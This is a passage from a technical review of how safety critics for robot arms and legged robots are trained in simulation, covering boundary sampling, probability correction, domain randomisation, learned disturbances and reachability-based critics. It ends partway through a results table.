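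Only 31.1 percent of the boundary runs in the second stage fell in the target zone of 30 to 70 percent success, although Kim expected about 40 percent from even sampling of the narrowed ranges. This is likely because step 2 considers one parameter at a time. For example, a friction bin can have a 50 percent success rate because runs with light objects always succeed and runs with heavy ones always fail, even though no single scene in the bin has an uncertain outcome.

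Kim's fitted boundary depends on both friction and mass. A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for a 50% chance of success. A 1 kg object needs 0.82 according to the published formula, although the accompanying text says 0.62. Separate ranges for friction and mass form a rectangle, which can't match this slanted boundary.

The search varies only the scene and leaves the actions to the scripted controller. To train a safety critic this way, a developer would also have to try several actions in each boundary scene.

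Labels near the boundary are also the most sensitive to errors in the simulator. If the real glass tilts 7 degrees per centimetre instead of 6, the true limit is about 2.1 cm, and every push between 2.1 and 2.5 cm has the wrong label. That makes about 4 percent of the labels wrong if the script draws pushes evenly between 0 and 8 cm, but about 36 percent if it draws them only between 2 and 3 cm.

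### Adversarial disturbances

An adversarial search looks for whatever makes the policy fail, such as a badly timed shove to the arm. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* trains a model to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, then concentrates the search on conditions with a high predicted risk. This search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing in simulated driving and humanoid locomotion.

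With no cap on force, these searches will soon produce shoves hard enough to tip any glass, which are useless as examples. They may also produce failures caused by faults in the physics engine. The developer therefore has to restrict the disturbances to ones that could plausibly happen, and watch a sample of the failures.

The disturbance can also change what the label means. If an adversary shoves the arm after every trial action, the label indicates whether the action leads to failure in the worst case, and the critic learns to treat nearly everything near the glass as dangerous. The developer can keep the label an ordinary failure probability by using the adversary only to find the starting state, then simulating what follows with normal disturbances.

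### Choosing examples where the model is uncertain

A search can also look for cases that are hard for the model to predict. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) did this for skill-effect models, which predict how a robot's action will change the arrangement of objects. Such a model might predict that groceries will move when the robot moves the bag they are in. It is not a safety critic, and a failure here means that the objects did not end up in the predicted arrangement.

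After a failure, the method generates 20 simulated examples and trains the model further on them. It chooses scenes in which the objects have the same relations as before the failure, such as "inside" or "left of". It then chooses actions whose results the model is least certain about. Stein variational inference, an optimisation method, adjusts all 20 candidates together and pushes them apart so that they don't all become the same example.

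In simulated tests with three, five and seven objects, the robot completed 86 percent of its tasks after this training. When Huang and colleagues instead randomised the scenes and held the actions constant in training, it completed 48 percent. The gap widened with the number of objects, from 90 versus 59 percent with three to 82 versus 36 percent with seven. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

The weaker version did not vary the actions at all, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing informative actions from the benefit of trying different ones. The other results are better evidence. The original model, trained on 40,000 examples, completed 11 percent of the tasks. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples raised this only to 16 percent. With the same kind of targeted examples, found by a simpler search that drew candidates at random and kept the suitable ones, the model completed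 53 percent.

For this kind of model, 20 well-chosen examples helped far more than 2,000 ordinary ones. A safety critic might benefit in the same way, but these experiments do not test that. They also cover only the kinds of task that had already gone wrong, so they don't show whether the extra training worsened performance on tasks the model could already handle.

### Why ordinary data are still necessary

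Most of a robot's actions are safe. If every training example has the gripper within 2 cm of the glass, the critic's score for an arm moving freely 20 cm away could be anything, because no training data covers that case. At 20 decisions a second, false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary actions would interrupt the robot every five seconds on average. The boundary runs in ROBOGATE have this gap, because every scene contains at least one obstacle and none shows a clear table.

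Targeted sampling can also raise or lower the failure rate. For the Franka arm, Kim found that the rate fell from 66.7 percent in the uniform runs to 36.1 percent near the boundary, because the controller failed in most ordinary scenes. With a competent policy, targeting raises the rate. Developers often aim for failures in about half the data, so that the critic gets enough examples of both outcomes.

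### Correcting the probabilities

If half of a critic's training pairs are failures, its output probabilities suit a setting where half of all actions fail. Suppose the critic is calibrated on its training data and outputs 0.90 for a group of pairs. That group then contains nine failures for every safe pair. If only 1 percent of ordinary pairs are failures, safe pairs outnumber failures 99 to 1, so the same group would contain nine failures for every 99 safe pairs. The true failure probability is 9/108, or about 0.08.

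The general rule works with odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of safety. If *q* is the share of failures in training, *r* is the ordinary share and $\hat p$ is the critic's output, the corrected probability *p* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\times\frac{r/(1-r)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

For *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.01, the rule gives:

| Critic's output | Corrected probability |
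|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |

A filter meant to intervene at a failure probability of 0.1 therefore needs a threshold of about 0.92 on the raw output. If the developer leaves the threshold at 0.1, the filter blocks even actions that fail only about once in 900 tries. The correction never changes the ranking of two actions, so a filter that only picks the safest candidate doesn't need it.

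The same issue arises when the collected data are ordinary but each training batch contains a fixed share of failures. Ju and colleagues suggest that replaying stored failures helps maintain calibration. Replay may well keep the critic's outputs from drifting as the policy improves, but the outputs still reflect the proportion of failures in the batches until someone corrects them.

An accurate result also requires a good estimate of the ordinary failure rate. If the true rate is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, an output of 0.90 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.22, not 0.08. The rate changes with the policy, the scenes and the filter, which prevents some failures.

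### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that only the label frequencies changed. The failures in training must resemble ordinary failures, and the safe pairs must resemble ordinary safe pairs:

$$P_{\text{train}}(s,a\mid y)=P_{\text{ordinary}}(s,a\mid y).$$

This holds if the developer collects random data, keeps every failure and discards safe pairs at random. It does not hold under targeted sampling, because that changes the situations in the data as well as the number of failures.

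For example, a dataset of 10,000 ordinary pairs might contain 100 failures. The gripper is close to the glass in 288 of the pairs, and 90 of those, or 31 percent, are failures. If the developer runs extra simulations until half of all pairs are close to the glass, failures rise to about 16 percent of the data, but a close pair still fails 31 percent of the time. A critic that takes the gripper's position as input can therefore learn this probability without any correction. Applying the formula to bring the overall failure rate from 16 percent down to 1 percent would wrongly lower the critic's estimate for close pairs from 31 percent to about 2 percent.

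Targeting a property that the critic can't measure, such as friction, causes a different error. In the earlier example, a push at a height of 10 cm tips the glass when friction is above 0.3. If friction is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, the glass tips in half of the scenes, so the critic should output 0.5. If the developer samples friction only from 0.25 to 0.5 to get more failures, the glass tips in 80 percent of the scenes, and the critic learns to output 0.8 for the same push.

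In that case the developer can weight each example by its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. Weights can't restore scenes that are missing from the data, such as those with friction below 0.25, so some of the data must come from the full range. If half the data comes from ordinary sampling and half from targeted sampling, the unweighted failure share for this push is 0.65, and weighting brings it back to 0.5. No weight then exceeds 2, so a few rare scenes can't dominate the training.

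Computing these weights requires a known sampling rule. Bisection and adversarial searches rarely have a simple one, because each trial depends on the results of earlier trials. A practical alternative is to train the critic on all the other data and then adjust its predicted probabilities using a purely random set held out from training. With a failure rate of 1 percent, 20,000 independent pairs would provide about 200 failures for that adjustment.

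## Randomising scenes, physics and sensors

Domain randomisation varies the simulated table, glass, friction and camera across state-action pairs. The critic's predicted failure risk is an average over all the simulated worlds it can't tell apart, so it can be low even for an action that always fails on the robot's real table. Randomisation also doesn't expose the critic to hazards that the simulator leaves out.

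The technique is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. They also describe a 1995 project that added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors, which they say was arguably the first to transfer a controller from simulation to a real robot. Recent methods mostly vary the simulator's own parameters.

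### What developers vary

| Property | Error it protects against in the glass task |
|---|---|
| Layout, object sizes and shapes | The critic memorises a few scenes or treats every glass as the same cylinder |
| Colours, textures, lighting, glare | The critic relies on an appearance that only the simulator produces |
| Friction, mass, bounciness | A push that slides the simulated glass tips the real one |
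| Motor strength, joint damping | The real arm pushes harder or brakes more slowly |
| Delays in sensing and commands | The real arm keeps moving after the command to stop |
| Camera position and angle | The critic misjudges where the glass stands |
| Depth noise, missing pixels | Clear glass leaves holes in the real depth image |

Small errors in these properties can change the outcome. In the earlier rollout, braking at step 35 stops the glass at a lean of 12 degrees. If the real arm reacts one step (50 milliseconds) late, the glass reaches 18 degrees and the same command fails. A camera mounted 1 degree off its assumed angle shifts the estimated position of a glass 1 metre away by about 1.7 cm.

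Physics and appearance affect training in different ways. Changing the lighting changes the image but not the label, so the critic learns to ignore lighting. If the nominal policy uses the same camera, however, lighting can also alter what the arm does next, and therefore the label. Friction does not show in the first image but can change the label, so identical inputs can carry different labels.

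Developers usually draw the parameters once per episode. Muratore and colleagues explain why with a stack of cubes. If the cubes change size during the run while their positions stay fixed, they lose contact or overlap, and the simulator produces movement with no physical cause. That movement could also create false failure labels for a safety critic. Random pushes on the arm or the glass can change at every step without this problem.

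The right amount of variation depends on the real system. Muratore and colleagues advise matching simulated noise to the precision of the real measurements, because too little noise has no effect and too much makes learning fail. Colours can be very unrealistic, and random patterns have made object detectors more robust, but Muratore and colleagues know of no evidence that impossible physics, such as a negative mass, helps. They also cite work by Alghonaim and Johns that found a strong correlation between rendering quality and how well vision-based models transferred, so realistic images are still worth having.

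*SPiDR* gives these ranges for a simulated four-legged robot that must run without exceeding its joint position limits. A motor's "gear" sets how strongly the motor acts on its joint.

| Property | Range in training | Range in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Torso density, amount added | 0 | −300 to 300 |
| Friction, amount added | 0 | −0.95 to 0 |
| Gear of the lift motors, multiplied by | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
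| Gear of the yaw motors, multiplied by | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Gear of the extension motors, multiplied by | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 |

Training varies only two of the five properties, while the test varies all five to imitate a real robot that differs from the simulator in ways the developer didn't randomise. Plain domain randomisation broke the safety limit in this test and in five other simulated tasks.

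### The critic learns an average over worlds

Suppose *N* training pairs give the critic the same observation *o* and action *a*, and *k* of them end in failure. The usual training loss for a predicted probability *p* is

$$L(p)=-k\ln p-(N-k)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at *p* = *k*/*N*. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each input therefore approaches

$$\hat p(o,a)=\int \Pr(\text{fail}\mid o,a,\xi)\;p(\xi\mid o,a)\,d\xi.$$

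Here ξ stands for everything the script drew at random, such as friction and mass. The second factor is the fraction of training examples that look like this one and came from world ξ, out of all those that look like this one. If the critic only has a camera, the average includes both a heavy steel cup and a light plastic cup painted to match it.

This average can hide a serious danger. Suppose the arm slides the glass toward the edge of the table at 40 cm per second, pushing near the base, and stops pushing when the centre of the glass is 5.8 cm from the edge. The glass then coasts a distance of

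$$x=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where *v* is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It coasts 1.6 cm when friction is 0.5 and 8.2 cm when friction is 0.1, so it goes over the edge whenever friction is below 0.14. If the script draws friction evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, that happens in 10 percent of the simulated worlds.

The critic has no information about friction, so it outputs 0.10 for this action on every table. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the action. On a real table with a friction coefficient of 0.12, the glass falls every time.

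The critic correctly predicts that about 100 glasses would fall across a thousand tables drawn from the simulated range. But one robot usually works at one table, and repeating the action there doesn't draw a new table from the range. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would block the action at the slippery table, but also at the 90 percent of tables where it is safe.

### Using earlier observations

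A critic that receives recent observations and actions can sometimes infer a property that no sensor measures. Suppose the arm first gently nudges the glass, and the glass visibly slips on 90 percent of slippery tables and 10 percent of the others. A slip is then evidence that the table is slippery.

Before the nudge, the odds that the table is slippery are 1 to 9. A slip is nine times as likely on a slippery table, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, and the critic should output 0.5. If the glass doesn't slip, the odds fall to 1 to 81, and the critic should output about 0.012. A second slip would raise the output to 0.9, provided the outcomes of the two nudges are independent once friction is known.

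With the threshold at 0.15, one nudge is enough for the filter to block the dangerous slide in nine out of ten attempts on slippery tables. In the tenth, the robot still drops the glass. The filter also blocks one in ten attempts on tables where the slide would have been safe. The nudge itself has to be safe too.

A history of earlier motion helps only if that motion depended on the hidden property. Moving the arm through free air can reveal a motor delay but not the friction of the table. The simulator also has to hold friction constant during an episode, or an early slip gives no information about what the glass will do later.

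The history must also be long enough. In its one camera-based experiment, *SPiDR* gives the policy three consecutive images, which can show how fast an object is moving but not what happened during a nudge several seconds earlier. It also notes that the best policy under domain randomisation may need to use history, although its main theory and experiments use only the current state for simplicity.

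### An error shared by every simulator

The average can also be wrong because all the simulated worlds share an error. The counterexample in *SPiDR* shows how this breaks a safety limit. The robot chooses one of two actions at the start, then moves to either a costly state or a harmless state and stays there. The costly state gives a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, while the harmless state gives neither.

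In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε, and the second with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward whose total cost stays within a limit. It discounts the future, multiplying costs by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and the corresponding limit of 4.95, the costs are:

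| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Second | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Training selects the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but on the real system it exceeds the limit. The simulators in this example are identical to one another, so averaging over them makes no difference, and the failure comes entirely from the error they share.

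*SPiDR* bounds the real cost by adding a term for this kind of mismatch:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average simulated cost of policy π. $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real outcomes of an action, which is the smallest average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. *L* is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The inner average is over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

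In the example, the two end states are a distance of 1 apart and 5 percent of the probability is in the wrong place, so *D* is 0.05 at the start and zero afterward. *L* is 10 and the first step has a weight of 0.1, so the second term is 0.9 × 10 ÷ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.45. Adding it gives 5.40 for the first action and 4.95 for the second, which are exactly the real costs. Applying the limit to this sum rules out the first action and allows the second.

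### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Nobody can compute that distance without data from the real robot. *SPiDR* replaces it with the disagreement among simulated worlds. During training, it does the following at every step:

1. The policy chooses an action in one randomised world.
2. The simulator tries the same action from the same state in *n* other randomised worlds.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of each component of the resulting states and adds these variances to get the disagreement *v*(*s*, *a*).
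4. It replaces the safety cost *c* with *c* + λ*v*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. The original world continues, and an ordinary training method learns from the penalised costs.

The penalty is small for a gripper moving through free air, because it ends up in nearly the same place in every world, and larger for a glass coasting toward the edge, because it slows down at different rates from world to world. In a simulated task where a cart swings up and balances a pole, disagreement was highest near the upright position, where a small difference can send the pole either way. Eight worlds were enough to keep three simulated robots within their safety limits, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

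The proof that real costs stay within the limit holds only if λ*v* is at least as large as the mismatch term. A second result supports this condition, but it assumes that the real system is close to the average of the randomised simulators, and it leaves an error term that doesn't shrink as *n* grows. An error that all the simulators share may produce little disagreement between them. In the three-state example, the disagreement comes only from the random outcomes and is 0.2475 for the dangerous action and 0.25 for the safe one, which is the wrong order.

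*SPiDR* trains a policy rather than a safety filter, although one of its training methods learns a critic that predicts the total penalised cost. A safety critic could use the same penalty to score uncertain actions as more dangerous. Its output would be a conservative score rather than a failure probability, so its threshold would need a different interpretation.

### Results on a car and a four-legged robot

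The real trials in *SPiDR* used a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had to reach a goal, and hard collisions had a higher cost than light touches. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, with a cost of 1 at any step when a joint passed 75 percent of its limit. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

The penalised policies stayed within the safety limit on both robots. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. The penalty didn't make the robots noticeably worse at their tasks, and it helped the car, because the ordinary policy often overshot the goal and the penalised one drove more slowly. The Go1 result also held with a second training algorithm.

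A simpler remedy, training with a cost limit of zero, reduced the car's real cost but not to the allowed level, partly because the algorithm couldn't find a policy that met such a strict limit.

*SPiDR* also reports that a competing method, RAMU, followed the commands in 12 percent of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained in a single simulated world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

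These results are strong for a method that changes so little of the training process, but the choice of λ weakens the claim of zero-shot safety. The recommended procedure starts with a large λ on the real robot and reduces it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment was already safe when λ was large enough, and later trials improved performance. However, a developer has to know in advance how large λ must be, which depends on how accurate the simulator is.

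### Worst cases and learned disturbances

Training on the worst outcome also avoids a misleading average. For the slide toward the edge, a worst-case critic outputs 1 on every table because the glass falls in at least one simulated world. A compromise, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst share of outcomes. Averaging the worst 20 percent gives 0.5 because friction is low enough for the glass to fall in half of those worlds.

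Random sampling is an unreliable way to find the worst case. Ten random draws of friction will all miss the slipperiest 10 percent of tables about 35 percent of the time. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead trains a network to search for bad outcomes. It uses a world model, a network that learns from recorded runs to predict what a robot's cameras and sensors will show after an action. The world model makes these predictions in a compressed internal description called a latent state.

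For each action, the world model predicts a distribution of next states. A second network, the learned disturbance, shifts that distribution toward failure. One limit caps how far it can shift the prediction, and another discourages states unlike those in the training data. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set both limits just wide enough to include a chosen share of real runs. The safety critic and a fallback policy then train against these bad but plausible outcomes.

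Seo and Bajcsy first tested this on a simulated car that had to stay out of a circle while disturbances pushed it off course. The car was simple enough for them to compute the correct set of unsafe states under the worst disturbance.

| Training method | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe | Test runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| Worst of 10 samples | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
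| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Learned disturbance | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

The learned disturbance had the fewest failures without many false alarms. Its advantage was smaller in a second version of the task, where the only disturbance was that the steering sometimes reversed. Worst-of-ten sampling classified states equally well there, probably because ten samples nearly always include the worse of two outcomes.

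The gap was wider in a simulated arm task with camera images. The arm had to tilt one block so that a second slid onto a third, while the simulator varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without giving the robot those values. With one of the task policies, 54 percent of runs failed without a filter. The failure rate stayed at 54 percent with a filter trained on average outcomes, but fell to 19 percent with the learned disturbance, as successful runs rose from 44 to 73 percent.

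In other tests, some of the filter's benefit came from stopping the robot before it finished the job. When Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 physics settings each, the filter reduced failures from 47 to 11 percent but raised successes only from 33 to 34 percent. More than half of the filtered runs therefore ended in neither success nor failure.

In another test, a real arm served a fried egg from a spatula, with different tapes on the spatula to vary its friction. The failure rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. The world model had learned from 900 real recordings, so this result isn't evidence of transfer from a simulator. A developer could apply the same idea to simulated physics by training an adversary to choose the friction from a measured range, but these experiments didn't test that.

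### When the ranges are too wide

Widening a range can make the critic refuse safe actions. Suppose real tables have friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5, and the developer sets the range to 0.02 to 0.5 to be safe. The slide toward the edge now fails in 25 percent of simulated worlds instead of 10 percent, so the critic's output rises above the 0.15 threshold. The filter will then block the action everywhere, mostly because of simulated tables with friction below 0.1, which is lower than on any real table.

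Worst-case training is even more sensitive. If the arm stops pushing when the glass is 12 cm from the edge, the glass falls only when friction is below about 0.07. No real table in this example is that slippery, but a worst-case critic rejects the action if the glass falls in even one simulated world. Averaging over the same range gives the action a score of about 0.10, which still allows it.

Seo and Bajcsy measured a similar effect by changing how far their disturbance could shift the world model's predictions. In the task with position disturbances, doubling the calibrated limit raised the share of safe states marked unsafe from 2.3 to 73.3 percent. Halving it raised the share of unsafe states marked safe from 6.6 to 27.1 percent. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the disturbance could produce implausible failures, and the success rate in the block task fell to 0 percent with both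 learned task policies and to 5 percent in the replayed human-controlled runs.

The best protection is to measure the real system. Muratore and colleagues describe estimating physical parameters and their uncertainty from recorded experiments, then using both to set the distribution the simulator samples from. For example, a delay measured at 40 ± 5 milliseconds gives the simulator a much narrower range than a guess of 0 to 200 milliseconds. The measurements also have to cover the places where the robot will work, because precise friction data from one laboratory table don't show how friction varies across a hundred kitchens.

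### Factors the simulator leaves out

Developers can randomise only what the simulator represents. If every simulated mug is empty, changing the mugs' mass and friction will never produce a coffee spill. The critic may then confidently give tilting a full mug a low risk score, because nothing spilled during its training.

The simulated race-car test in *SPiDR* shows that wider ranges may not make up for missing physics. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. Plain domain randomisation still exceeded the safety limit with the throttle setting's range widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Of the methods tested, only the penalised one met the limit. Its disagreement measure didn't account for tyre forces either, so it probably succeeded by encouraging slower driving, which is also safer when tyres can slip.

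That kind of general caution won't help if the factor missing from the simulator matters in situations that look ordinary. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) study these situations, which they call blind spots, in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car treats an ambulance as a large white car and keeps driving when it should pull over.

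More simulated data can't fix this problem, because the car's internal description is the same for both vehicles. Retraining the policy on real data isn't a complete fix either, because the policy would still need to produce two different actions from that one description. Uncertainty estimates can also mislead, because they may be low in exactly the cases where the car is wrong.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore use human feedback to train a separate model that predicts where blind spots are. A person either demonstrates the task or watches the system and corrects unacceptable actions. The same observation can receive conflicting labels, because pulling over is right for the ambulance and wrong for the white car. A statistical method estimates how noisy the feedback is and combines the labels for each observation. The model predicts the chance that an observation matches at least one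 real situation in which the planned action would cause a serious error. When that chance is high, the system asks a person for help.

Corrections were generally informative because they were direct feedback on the system's own actions. Demonstrations sometimes didn't cover important errors, since a skilled person may never enter the situations where the system would fail. In other cases, they gave the system enough information to avoid dangerous areas altogether.

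The approach works only if the hidden factor is related to something the system can observe. Emergency vehicles tend to be large or have particular colours, and full mugs may be more common beside a coffee machine. If full and empty mugs appear equally often in every visible setting, the model can only mark all mugs as risky or none of them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method only in two simulated games, so its usefulness for a robot arm is unproven.

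## How the critic is trained

The developer trains a neural network on the labelled state-action pairs by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Most safety critics use one of three objectives. A classifier learns to predict whether failure will occur within a fixed number of steps, a recursive critic learns a discounted failure score, and a reachability critic learns the lowest future safety margin. The objectives differ most in their assumptions about what the robot will do after the action being evaluated. If the simulator can record complete rollouts under a known policy, learning directly from the recorded outcomes is simplest. In the one close comparison below, this worked at least as well as recursion.

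### Classifying horizon labels

The classifier's output $\hat p(s,a)$ estimates the probability of failure within the next *H* steps. Given *N* training pairs, the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{class}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\ln\hat p(s_i,a_i)+(1-y_i)\ln\big(1-\hat p(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the horizon label of pair *i*, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. For a pair that ended in failure, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

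As with the branching labels, the critic's output reflects what followed the trial action in the rollouts, either the nominal policy or an emergency stop. The equation looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to record which one was used.

Labelling each pair also requires simulating *H* further steps. If a rollout reaches its time limit without a failure, the pairs in its last *H* steps have no known label. The developer should leave these pairs out of the training data, since labelling them safe would be wrong wherever a failure would have occurred soon after the time limit.

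### Passing a failure score backwards

A recursive critic can learn from single steps. Srinivasan and colleagues call their version safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). It uses the equation

$$Q(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

*Q* is the failure score, and *c*(*s*) is 1 if the state *s* is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The next state is *s*′, the policy's next action is *a*′, and the average is over the randomness in both. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. A failed state therefore scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the average score one step later.

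Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of this equation on recorded steps. An older copy of the network computes the score on the right side, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. The critic first learns that the step just before a failure scores γ, then that the step before that scores γ², and so on.

Because of the discount, the score isn't a probability. With γ = 0.99, a failure certain to occur after 50 further steps scores 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An action with a 61 percent chance of failing at the very next step scores about 0.60. A filter can't distinguish these cases, although the first leaves plenty of time to stop.

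The effect is much stronger with Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. A failure certain to occur in six steps scores 0.12, so the filter blocks the action. If the failure is seven steps away, the score drops to 0.08 and the filter allows the action, so these settings in effect limit the filter to failures within six steps.

Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the score equals the failure probability when the discount is exactly 1 and each episode ends at its first violation. But with a discount of 1, training can leave a bad initial guess uncorrected. If the arm is parked and nothing in the scene moves, the equation becomes *Q* = *Q*, which any number satisfies. With a discount of 0.99, it becomes *Q* = 0.99*Q*, and the only solution is 0.

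### Whose later actions count

SQRL's score is meant to estimate the failure risk of a constrained policy, one that may take only actions the critic scores below the threshold. This definition is circular, because the critic's scores determine which actions the policy may take, which in turn affects the scores. Srinivasan and colleagues found that early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, so they drew the next action *a*′ from the unconstrained policy when computing targets. The score is therefore closer to the unconstrained policy's failure risk. Their safety proof assumes an exactly correct critic for the constrained policy, so it doesn't apply to the critic they trained.

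Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) uses the same recursion for a pair of policies. A task policy does the job, and a recovery policy takes over when the critic's score is too high. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that lower this score. A poor recovery policy therefore makes many situations look dangerous, and their scores should fall as the policy improves.

The earlier glass rollout, in which braking works until step 35, shows how much the assumption matters. The table gives the correct undiscounted estimate for continuing to move for one more step.

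| Later behaviour | Output | Keep moving at step 30 | Keep moving at step 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | Failure probability | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained policy that brakes in time if it can | Failure probability | 0 | 1 |
| Best available rescue | Lowest tilt margin | 15° | −3° |

A critic for the nominal policy signals an intervention at step 30 or earlier. The other two let the arm continue until just before braking would no longer help. Waiting interrupts the robot less, but it relies on the rescue working on the real robot, where one extra step of delay would tip the glass.

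### Early results with recursive critics

In SQRL the robot first practised an easier task in a simulator where failure was acceptable, and the critic learned alongside the policy. The critic then restricted the policy while the policy learned a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. Without a safety critic, it fell about three times as often. A simulated hand turning a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any of the other methods, but did the task worse than a hand trained without a critic.

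Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on a smaller store of recent runs, which in their experience gave better failure estimates. Early in training, the policy was clumsy and often failed even after a careful action, so a critic that learns from all past runs can come to treat careful actions as dangerous. Developers who collect random actions for a fixed nominal policy can avoid this problem by letting that policy take over after each one.

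They also tested changes in physics. In one task, they raised the robot's foot friction by 25 percent between practice and the harder phase. In another, they randomised the foot friction and the masses of the body and legs, and report that the robot could still learn safely. They took this as a sign that the approach might help with sim-to-real transfer, but they ran the test only in simulation and left real manipulation tasks to future work.

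### Passing the lowest margin backwards

A reachability critic replaces the failure score with a safety margin, such as 15 degrees minus the tilt of the glass. The name comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for computing the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The exact computation uses a grid over all the state variables and quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) adapted the problem so that a network could learn an approximate solution. They checked the learned results against exact solutions and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

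Written for state-action pairs, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) do in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, the update is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here *Q* is the safety value, so high now means safe, and ℓ(*s*) is the current safety margin. The maximum selects the best next action, and the minimum takes the lower of the current margin and the best value still available. If γ were 1, only the minimum would remain, and *Q* would be the lowest margin under the best possible rescue. For a continuous action such as a gripper movement, a program can't test every *a*′, so a second network learns to propose the rescue. The accuracy of *Q* then depends on how good that network's rescues are.

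The discount makes each update a contraction, meaning it brings any two candidate value functions closer together. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. With a discount of 0.99, the remaining error at least halves about every 69 updates, and with 0.999, about every 690. These guarantees apply to exact updates and do not extend to a neural network that approximates them.

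Discounting distorts this value too. Suppose the tilt margin is 15 degrees now, the glass will reach −3 degrees in *n* steps whatever the robot does, and it then stays there. Working backwards through the update gives

$$V_0=15-18\,\gamma^{\,n}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and *n* = 50, the value is about 4 degrees, so the critic marks the state as safe although failure is certain. The sign is correct only for failures at most 18 steps away. Using γ = 0.999 would extend this limit to about 180 steps, which is why developers usually raise γ toward 1 during training.

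Letting the simulation run until the glass is lying on the table also helps, because the margin then ends at −75 degrees and the discounted value stays negative for failures up to roughly 178 steps away, even at γ = 0.99. A script that stops each run at the first violation loses this benefit.

### Learning from many steps at once

With one-step updates, news of a failure travels back through a rollout one step at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, instead let each target cover many recorded steps. With the sign turned round so that high means safe, their target is

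$$y_t^{(n)}=\min\{\ell_t,\ \ell_{t+1},\ \dots,\ \ell_{t+n-1},\ b\},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the recorded margin at step *t*. The method draws *n* at random, with an average of 1/(1 − λ) steps before any limit set by the length of the recording. The last entry, *b*, is the critic's own estimate at step *t* + *n*. The method uses that estimate with probability δⁿ and otherwise ignores it, so the critic depends less on its own guesses when the recording covers more steps. This version has no maximum over actions, so it describes the policy that made the recording and not the best rescue.

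Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with a random disturbance at the start of each episode. The table gives the share of doomed states that each critic marked as safe.

| Training target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Flying balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
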